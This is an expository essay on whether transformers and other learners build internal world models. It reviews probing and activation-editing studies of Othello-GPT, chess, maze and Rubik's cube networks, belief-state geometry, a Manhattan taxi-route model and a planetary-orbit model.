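The classic study of organised knowledge is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* by Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981). They asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken one course to sort 24 mechanics problems from a textbook into groups without solving them. The undergraduates put spring problems together and inclined-plane problems together. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle that would solve them, so a spring problem and an inclined-plane problem could go in the same group if both required conservation of energy.

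The groups were small, and sorting problems is not the same as solving them. Still, the result shows why it matters how people organise their knowledge. Someone who files knowledge under "springs" will not think of it when she faces a problem about a slope, even if the same law would solve both problems.

People are worse at keeping their knowledge consistent when they revise it. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had volunteers read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint when asked about the thick smoke. Since people have general intelligence, it can't require perfectly organised knowledge.

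### From people to machines

Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017) turned findings like these into a list of requirements in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They wanted machines to build causal models of the world instead of only recognising patterns, to start with an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and to build new concepts from reusable parts. One of their examples was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network trained on the equivalent of 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as well as a professional tester with two hours of practice. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have to train again.

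This gap has since narrowed. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) reports that a program called EfficientZero beat the human benchmark on the median game after two hours of play. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and planned with it, which supports the first requirement on the list. But it had no built-in intuitive physics or psychology, so the second requirement looks less necessary, at least for Atari. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind had predicted something similar in a reply to Lake and colleagues. They accepted most of the list but thought that machines should learn these ingredients with as little human design as possible.

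This evidence is limited because it all comes from one family of minds. Rats and people inherited the hippocampus from a common ancestor, so finding place cells in both does not show that the same solution evolved twice. Human minds also work under particular limits, since a child hears a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on and has to act on what she knows within seconds. Maps, compact concepts and general principles help people learn a lot from little experience, and a machine with far more experience might need them less. Extra experience is less likely to make up for their absence on problems that nobody has met before. Relying on it would also not count as intelligence if intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, as the AI researcher François Chollet proposes.

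Some philosophers think the search for representations is a mistake. *Beyond representation*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Synthese*, rejects the view that real intelligence requires mental representations whose content helps to cause behaviour. *Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract from the University of Luxembourg, makes a similar case. It argues that scientists disagree about what a mental representation is, and that psychology, neuroscience and AI all have usable definitions of intelligence that never mention one. It adds that the physical pattern in a brain moves the muscles, and what the pattern is about may have no further effect. If so, a test that requires content to cause behaviour would disqualify humans. The abstract proposes judging systems by their success, the complexity of their mechanisms and the way they learn. Language models would still fall short of people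 in some respects, because they need many more examples and learn less flexibly than children.

The argument works against anyone who makes representation part of the definition of intelligence, but it has less force against the claim that capable systems in fact succeed by using representations. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski argue that an agent that can learn from its mistakes must be able to misrepresent things. If Ana walks to a closed bridge, the natural explanation is that her map showed it as open, and the error shows her what to correct. Experimenters don't need to settle the metaphysics of representation, since a successful intervention shows that the supposed content helps to predict and control the system.

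### Does intelligence need new concepts?

People who forecast AI also disagree about whether children create concepts or recombine them. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who posts as TsviBT, uses "general intelligence" to mean the kind that gives humanity its large effects on the world, in which people work out how to work things out. In the discussion that followed, he put creating concepts near the centre of this ability. He thinks that adults underrate how much a child does in constructing her world, and that almost every child has nearly everything that matters for intelligence.

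He guessed that a language model could learn a new category like "red and smaller than a microwave" from examples, but he didn't find that very impressive. He suggested a harder test in *Views on when AGI comes*: remove everything related to angular momentum from a model's training data, then see whether it can answer questions about angular momentum after a few examples and some time to think.

One reader replied that a reasoning model given several suitable problems would probably notice that the same quantity, position crossed with momentum, kept appearing. Benson-Tilsen conceded that this would not surprise him much and called his own example confused. Physicists had worked on angular momentum long before anyone defined the cross product, so it is unclear what the experimenter should delete. He now thought that most concepts are large and spread across intellectual history. He settled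 on a different sign, a model that produces new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at a comparable rate, in a field that needs them.

Another participant denied that new concepts matter most. In this view, which resembles Fodor's, creativity mostly consists of combining existing concepts, and very clever people are faster, have better building blocks and search among them more efficiently. The participant said the models of the time did not routinely detect errors in their reasoning or persist with long plans. A third participant argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so a system that skilfully used the concepts already in books could become far more capable than people, and could even improve itself. Benson-Tilsen replied that he didn't think language models used existing concepts skilfully.

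This disagreement is partly about words, because a good enough combination of old concepts is a new concept for most purposes. Exact number may be a combination of a counting list and a sense of small quantities, but only a child who has it can think about exactly seven things. In practice, people disagree about how often a capable agent needs to form new concepts for itself. Someone doing familiar work in an established field may never need to, since other people have already supplied the concepts. A scientist whose field lacks adequate concepts can't borrow them, and neither, on a smaller scale, can someone who meets an unfamiliar device without a manual.

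## Transformers trained on board games, mazes and hidden processes

Psychologists have to infer what a person's mental map of a city contains, because they can't inspect it directly. A transformer is easier to study, since researchers can choose everything it learns from. They can train it on records of a simple game, then compare the true position at every step with what a probe reads from the activations. If the game allows far too many sequences to memorise, good predictions must come from something other than recall. Researchers can also test situations that could never have occurred in the training data, which is hard to do with a model trained on much of the internet.

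### An inner Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

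The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, called Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The training data didn't include colours, flips or the grid layout of the squares. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

After training on the random games, Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. For the version trained on championship games, the figure was about 5 per cent. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, a quarter of the total. When tested on games with that opening, this copy's top choice was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

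Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from Othello-GPT whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, misreading at least 20 per cent of the squares, compared with roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent, but stayed above 25 per cent on the untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, but in a nonlinear form.

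To test whether the network used this board, the researchers picked a disc and adjusted the activations until the probe read the opposite colour. They had to repeat the edit in several layers, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc. They then compared the network's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so this is good evidence that the network uses its record of the board to choose moves.

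### Mine and yours

The representation appeared nonlinear because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

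A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

c = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases. A linear probe therefore can't recover the colour, even from a network that contains both values. Othello-GPT has little reason to compute the colour, since the rules are the same for both players. Probing a network for the categories that a person would use may miss the categories that the network uses.

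The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

High accuracy is less impressive if most of the board is easy to guess. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the mine-and-yours probe works even on an Othello-GPT with only one layer. To measure how much of the board can be predicted without working out any flips, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple predictors on who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago. They got about 80 per cent of squares right. The linear probe for black and white scored 74 per cent, which is achievable without any knowledge of flips. The probe for mine and yours closed more than nine-tenths of the gap between the simple predictors and a perfect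 score. On Garg's figures, the mine-and-yours board therefore passes a test much like the one that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a "learned" world model.

The result also holds across different networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them reached up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that matches a model's features to the board without labelled examples, and the models learned very similar features.

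Othello-GPT may also have learned something about the layout of the squares. When Li and colleagues plotted the vectors their probes used for each square, the vectors for neighbouring squares lay near one another and together formed a rough grid. Such an arrangement would be a representational space in a modest sense. But neighbouring squares often hold similar discs, so the pattern may reflect those correlations. The probes for an untrained network also showed a jumbled version of the grid.

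### Many local rules

A person would work out the position after 40 moves by replaying the game, placing each disc and turning over the ones it trapped. Othello-GPT can't do this because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It finishes computing the board after the previous move only in its later layers, which is too late to use that board to compute the next one.

In 2024, researchers examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT to see what it does instead. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is reasonable because the player who has just moved is the opponent of the one about to move, and a new disc at the end of a row often captures the discs next to it. Sometimes the update is wrong, and other neurons correct it in later layers. The neuron's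 rule applies only to this part of the board.

The group found similar specialisation in the choice of moves. Neurons in just three of the layers detected almost perfectly about three-quarters of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps in choosing a move because nobody can reach a corner in the first few turns. The group's best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag" of independent heuristics, or rules of thumb, but they couldn't rule out that it also contains a more compact procedure.

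A network can have a world model and still compute it with local rules. The probes and edits test what the network represents, and the study of neurons examines how it computes that representation. An electronic circuit similarly adds numbers through many simple operations on single digits. Because the network has so few layers, making many checks in parallel may even be close to the best method available.

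Local rules can identify legal moves correctly on any board, even an impossible one, if they cover every relevant arrangement, because a move is legal when at least one of those arrangements is on the board. This may be why the edits to impossible boards worked so well. The local rules that reconstruct the board from the moves are only right most of the time, so they seem more likely to fail in unusual games.

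Othello-GPT appears to have learned many separate versions of the rule about trapped discs, which counts against a compact transition model. Someone who understands Othello knows one rule and can apply it anywhere, even on a larger board. Nanda and colleagues did, however, find a direction in the activations that marks the discs flipped by the latest move, and subtracting it changed the predicted moves roughly as expected. This shows that the network represents a change that has already happened, but not that it can work out the board after a hypothetical move.

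The network can also choose moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty by then, and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these late positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods at once.

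### Chess and mazes

Adam Karvonen (2024) extended the Othello work to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained a transformer to predict the next character in records of real games. Linear probes recovered the board from the network's activations, and he could edit this internal board. The network also estimated the players' skill, which isn't visible on the board but helps predict their moves. None of this requires looking ahead, although there is evidence that some chess networks do that too.

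A transformer that solves mazes gets a new layout in every prompt, as a list of which cells connect, whereas an Othello board always starts the same way. Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found that a linear probe could reconstruct a whole maze from the activations at a single token, so the network had gathered connections from all over the prompt there.

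Spies and colleagues, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), edited the features that represented individual connections in a maze. Adding a connection was easier than removing one. They also tested mazes with more connections than any in the training data. The networks could handle these mazes when the researchers added the extra connections by editing the activations, but not when the same mazes were given as ordinary input. This suggests that a network can fail at an unfamiliar problem because it can't form a representation of the problem from the input, even though it could use that representation if it had it.

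### Whether a better state representation helps

None of these results shows that a network with a better inner board is more capable. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, tested whether it is, using 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's cubes. They gave transformers a scrambled cube and trained them to write the shortest sequence of moves that solves it. The input never showed the cube between moves. Some networks also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either beforehand on sequences of random moves or at the same time as they learned the solutions. The researchers then trained the networks with reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that solved the cube.

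The extra training made the state of the cube easier to decode and made the networks rely on it more. When the researchers replaced the represented cube with a different one, equally far from solved, these networks more often switched to a move that suited the new cube.

They solved more cubes too. On the larger cube, a network counted as successful if it needed at most three moves more than the minimum:

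| Training | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| Cube states first, then solutions | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| Cube states and solutions together | 25.7% | 29.6% |

The last row is the most informative because its networks trained on the same cubes and solutions as the networks in the first row. But they got more feedback on each one, which may explain part of the benefit.

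Gupta and colleagues also trained 41 networks for each cube with different amounts of state prediction, and compared each network's probe accuracy with its gain from reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.80 for the small cube but only 0.35 for the large one. It rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when they left out the networks with the lowest probe accuracy. They explain that some of those networks solved almost nothing, so there was no success to reward. That is a reasonable ground for excluding them, but the higher correlations depend on it. Networks with better representations had also trained for longer, so the correlation can't show that the representations alone caused the larger gains.

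State prediction helped only up to a point. With a fixed amount of data to divide between predicting states and learning solutions, the networks that trained longest did best when about an eighth of it went to predicting states. The experiment comes closer to flexible deployability than the work on Othello, since what a network learned from random moves later helped it to solve cubes. But the network needed further training before it could use that knowledge to solve them.

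### Keeping track of a hidden state

Anyone who knows all the moves in an Othello game can work out the board exactly, but much of the world can't be worked out exactly from what we observe. Suppose Ana's tram line is either running normally or disrupted, and she can't tell which from her stop. Each tram is on time with probability 0.8 if the line is normal and 0.2 if it is disrupted. From one tram to the next, the line stays in the same condition with probability 0.9. Ana starts out thinking the two conditions are equally likely.

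The first tram is on time. Her belief that the line is normal becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The line may change before the next tram, which brings the figure down slightly:

0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the second tram is on time as well, she gets

0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

Ana doesn't have to remember the individual trams, because this one number contains everything in their history that helps predict the future. But to update it correctly, she has to know how the line tends to change. So a good predictor of a hidden process needs something equivalent to a transition model as well as an estimate of the current state.

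Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule. The belief state η is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. For each token x there is a matrix T(x) whose entries give the probability of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another. The new belief is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries above it. For an on-time tram the matrix has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying even odds by it gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum gives (0.74, 0.26), as before. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) sets out how the same vector gives the probability of any future sequence, by multiplying it by one matrix for each token. For Ana, with her belief at 0.74, the chance that the next two trams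 are both on time is about 0.45.

Beliefs about two hidden states can be plotted as points on a line, and beliefs about three as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states, for which the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a shape that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer on the process's output and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final layer to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the projected activations, including those they had not used to fit the map. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong input, the pattern collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

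Shai and colleagues also found that a network represents these probabilities even when it doesn't need them to predict the next token. They trained it on a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers to find it.

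The researchers did not edit the beliefs, so the experiment shows that the beliefs can be decoded but not that the network uses them. The theory also doesn't require a linear code. A transformer built by hand predicts the three-bit process perfectly without one, so the linear form reflects what training tends to produce. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) begins to explain the mechanism by treating attention as moving information within the space of beliefs. It also reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

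Othello is a special case of this theory. The board determines which moves can follow, so Shai and colleagues identify the belief state in such games with the board itself. A network can't give every possible board its own dimension, so it has to compress. One way to do this is to encode each square separately, as Othello-GPT does.

### From small worlds to text

These experiments show that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can form an internal record of a world it never observes directly, and that this record can causally affect its predictions. It is no longer plausible that such training can produce only a list of surface correlations.

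It is less clear whether training on ordinary text has the same effect. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million complete games, all on one board with fixed rules. A text usually describes a situation once, leaves most of it out and may contain errors. Nobody can write down the true state of the world behind a novel, so researchers often have nothing to check a probe's output against. Even some fairly small worlds give untidy results, such as the incoherent street map that researchers recovered from a transformer trained on taxi rides. Othello-GPT may also be unusually large for its task, with about 25 million weights for a single game. It could hold a separate rule for every part of the board, while a language model with far more to learn might have to use the same rules in different situations.

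*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models trained on text, using 40 hidden processes whose correct belief states were known. Thirty of the processes were invented for the study. The models had to work out each process from a prompt containing a long string of the letters F, Q and V. After thousands of letters, linear probes could read the correct belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. Editing the activations in ways that kept the belief accurate left the predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse.

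So the geometry isn't limited to networks trained only on one process. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and strings of random letters are very different from ordinary prose. The models also didn't use all the information in their activations that could have improved their predictions. The main model in the study typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that looks only at the last four or so letters.

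## Disputed cases: a taxi map and planetary orbits

Othello-GPT predicts well and contains a record of the board. But two other experiments, one on taxi rides and one on planetary orbits, seemed to show that a transformer can predict its small world accurately without a coherent model of it. Other researchers have since re-examined both experiments, and both results now look less simple.

### Directions through Manhattan

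Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives the starting junction and the destination, followed by compass directions, such as N, NE or W, and a token marking the taxi's arrival. It doesn't include the junctions in between, so a transformer can locate the taxi only by combining the starting junction with the directions so far.

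The researchers trained separate networks on each of three sets of rides. The first set contained shortest routes. For the second, they varied the street lengths slightly to imitate traffic before finding the shortest routes. The third contained 91 million random walks, which wander and often overshoot the destination.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. The turn they rated most likely was legal more than 99 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could recover the taxi's current junction from their activations with at least 91 per cent accuracy. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time between pairs of junctions that had not appeared together in its training data.

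However, legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

### Two tests, tried on four junctions

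Vafa and colleagues' own tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. It implies that two histories lead to the same state if the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one but not the other, though even the shortest such continuation may be several steps long.

A town with just four junctions, one at each corner of a block, is enough to show how the tests work. Two-way streets run along the block's north, east and south sides, and the west side has no street.

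| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| North-west | East |
| North-east | West, south |
| South-east | North, west |
| South-west | East |

The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same junction, with the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Suppose a taxi starts at the north-east corner and returns there by going either west and then east, or south and then north. After either loop, it can go south and then west. A network fails if it allows "south, west" after the first loop but rules out the final "west" after the second. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations after one route, and the network fails if any turn in them falls below that threshold after the other.

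The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states, such as the north-west and south-west corners. The only legal turn from either corner is east, so looking one turn ahead can't separate them. But "east, south" is legal from the north-west corner and not from the south-west one. The test collects continuations of this kind, which are legal from one state and break down at the last turn from the other. It gives two scores:

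recall = real differences that the network respects / all real differences

precision = differences the network makes that are real / all differences it makes

A network that allowed "east, south" from both corners would miss a real difference, which would lower its recall. One that allowed "east, north" from the north-west corner but not the south-west one would get the difference backwards, which would lower its precision.

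The researchers also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn or with the legal turn it had rated least likely. They always left enough moves to reach the destination.

| Training rides | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 10% random detours | Valid rides, 75% least-likely detours |
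|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

The networks trained on shortest routes failed after a few detours. The network trained on random walks handled all but the heaviest interference and distinguished states almost perfectly, but it failed the compression test half the time. It would have scored 100 per cent on compression if the test had covered only the next turn.

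Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They collected its routes between 6,400 random pairs of junctions and wrote a program to build a map from them, using a real street wherever one fitted and inventing one only when none did. The resulting map had streets that passed over other streets and streets labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they rejected the explanation that the network had the right map and made occasional mistakes.

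On the same tests, the Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and played almost perfectly after detours, whereas the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and soon made illegal moves. In both Othello and Manhattan, models trained on random games or routes did better than models trained on expert games or efficient routes. A likely reason is that such expert games and efficient routes cover only a small part of what is possible.

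Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further clues consistently in only 21 per cent of cases. These models are now old, and the test is strict, since one inconsistent answer out of five counts as failure. Still, the result shows that a model can be good at finding answers without reliably tracking which arrangements remain possible.

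### Inside the random-walk network

In a September preprint, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and reached a very different conclusion. They averaged the activations over many visits to each junction and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction in activation space for each junction. On new rides, they checked which junction's average was nearest to the activations. For 99.6 per cent of junctions, the nearest average matched the taxi's true position at least 90 per cent of the time.

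They then edited the position to see whether the network used it. In each trial, the taxi was one move from its destination, and the edit placed it at another junction, also one move from the destination but on a different side. The network chose the right move for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it only 8 per cent of the time when the edit used randomly chosen junctions.

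To test whether the network also represents the streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted a junction into the activations, supplied a turn and checked which junction's direction grew most. The correct next junction ranked first out of 4,516 for 76.6 per cent of the streets tested, and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. A linear probe also identified where each legal turn would lead, including turns the taxi didn't take, with 89.2 per cent accuracy at junctions left out of its training. So the network has a state representation and at least much of a transition model.

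The junctions' directions also encode the city's layout. A linear probe almost perfectly predicted the latitude and longitude of junctions it hadn't been trained on (R² = 0.99), compared with R² of about 0.5 in an untrained network. The directions therefore form a representational space, though the researchers don't show that the network uses this layout.

Besides the map, the network has a "goal compass", a circular pattern in its activations that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi headed that way with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of turns were still legal, but the share of distant destinations that the taxi reached fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

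Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network meets the two conditions philosophers set for a map, since its internal states correspond to the city and it uses them to choose moves. That seems right for the task it was trained on. The map could perhaps support other tasks too. The network normally wanders, as its training rides do, and its routes were on average 3.7 times longer than necessary. Adding a single vector to its activations cut this to about 1.3 times, with only a small loss in the number of destinations reached. The network can therefore find fairly direct routes with the map it has, although someone had to change its activations from outside.

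### How overlapping codes cause wrong turns

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the network's illegal turns to superposition. Its vectors have 1,600 dimensions, but 90 per cent of the variation among the 4,516 junctions lies in 244 of them, so the junctions' directions overlap. The angle between a junction and its nearest neighbour in this space averages 48 degrees, whereas two random directions would be almost at right angles. As a result, whenever the network represents one junction strongly, it also partly activates others.

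Some simple algebra shows when this goes wrong. Let w be the strength of the signal for the true junction, c the cosine of the angle between the true junction and a wrong one (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), and e the noise that happens to favour the wrong one. The wrong junction has strength cw + e, so it becomes the strongest if

e > (1 − c)w

In mistakes from which the network soon recovered, w was typically 360 and c was 0.65. Noise of 126 was enough to cause the mistake, a little over twice the typical level of 56. With thousands of wrong junctions, it's not surprising that one sometimes gets that much noise. A junction with almost nothing in common with the true one, with a c of only 0.08, would have needed noise of 331. But in the worst failures, w fell to about 171, and noise of 157 was enough even for a junction like that.

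The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations are very rare in training, where a typical ride starts nine moves from its destination. Vafa and colleagues' random pairs were typically 32 moves apart, which produced more of these situations. They made up only 5.4 per cent of the situations in this test, but 57 per cent of the rides that left the map left it in one of them. Least-likely detours also put the taxi in these situations, because the turn the network gives the lowest probability almost always leads away from the destination.

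This also explains why Vafa and colleagues' control was misleading. They changed the labels of turns at random, but a network that tracks its position incorrectly makes a different kind of error. It may output a turn that would be right a few streets away and then continue from the wrong position, which can make its map look inaccurate even when it isn't.

Many of these mistakes do no harm because of how the network arranges the junctions. Junctions with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, and 91 per cent of junctions are closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. In the four-junction town, the north-west and south-west corners would have similar codes, since a taxi can only go east from either. If the network confused them, its next turn would still be legal. It would be less likely to confuse the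 north-west corner with the north-east one, a mistake that might make it turn west, where there is no street.

The network still has to correct its position before the next turn or two. Suppose a taxi goes east from the north-west corner to the north-east corner. A network that had wrongly placed it at the south-west corner would now place it at the south-east corner and might send it north. The network can often recover because it reads its position from a record of several earlier positions as well as from the latest one. When the researchers erased the earlier positions from rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current junction fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent.

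As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move. The share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, successful detours from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation but doesn't complete it, because more than a quarter of the detours still failed even though the researchers were in effect telling the network where it was.

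### When tests of output and of activations disagree

The compression test was meant to show whether a network recognises that two routes end in the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, they could read the correct junction from the activations at the end of both routes. In another experiment, they changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, so the test seems to have measured mainly how hard the rest of the trip was.

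The compression test can also err in the other direction. At one early stage of training, a smaller random-walk network scored 0.40 for compression, although fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on real streets. The network's predictions after two routes can match because it allows the same wrong turns after both.

Tests of activations have weaknesses too, because the method that reads a position most accurately may not come closest to what the network uses. In one of the networks trained on shortest routes, a trained probe read the taxi's position with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 54 per cent for the averaged directions. But editing along the probe's directions led the network to choose the right move in 20.5 per cent of trials, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averaged directions.

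Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still largely holds for the two networks trained on shortest routes. At a threshold of 90 per cent accuracy, the averaged directions identified only 13 per cent of the junctions in one network and 17 per cent in the other, and probes for the streets also did badly. Both networks do have goal compasses, which may help to explain how they found good routes despite their poor maps. The output tests also ranked the three networks correctly. But it was wrong to attribute the random-walk network's failures to its map, because they came from trouble keeping track of the taxi's position on it.

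A better map doesn't guarantee better driving, either. Two smaller random-walk networks completed about 78 per cent of detours, compared with 63 per cent for the large one, although their maps were no better on most measures. The smaller networks lost track of their position less often. They were also trained on six times as much data, counting repeats, so their size may not explain the difference.

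All of this comes from one preprint, which other groups have had only weeks to check. Its detailed account of errors covers a single network in a world where every turn has one fixed result. Still, it shows that a network can contain a faithful map and give incoherent directions, a possibility that Vafa and colleagues had thought they could rule out.

### A test based on new tasks

Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs many other things. If a planet and its sun have masses m₁ and m₂ and are a distance r apart, the force between them is

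F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and another group of colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that can predict orbits has found anything like this law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of positions. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Their inductive-bias probe doesn't read activations but tests how a trained network adapts to new tasks. In the four-junction town, an experimenter would toss a coin for each junction and label it 0 or 1. She would train the network further on a few routes, each with the label of the junction where it ends, and ask it to label other routes. Then she would start again with new coin tosses, many times over. The method gives two scores:

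respecting state = chance of equal labels for two routes that end in the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − chance of equal labels for two routes that end in different states

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get. They need both scores because a network that gave every route the same label would respect states perfectly but fail to distinguish any of them.

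For orbits, the true state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then tested the force directly by training the network to predict its strength in thousands of solar systems. They used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. On one sample, the best fit made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which is physically meaningless. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of four other samples. When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true state, the same search found Newton's law every time.

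The team also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and 10 unlabelled values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The experiment was small, and newer models have since replaced these three. But all three had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, so a model can evidently state a law without recognising where it applies.

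### What the probe found in Othello

On Othello, the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A copy trained only on the small labelling tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not raised either score, which is surprising because networks of this kind usually contain a readable board.

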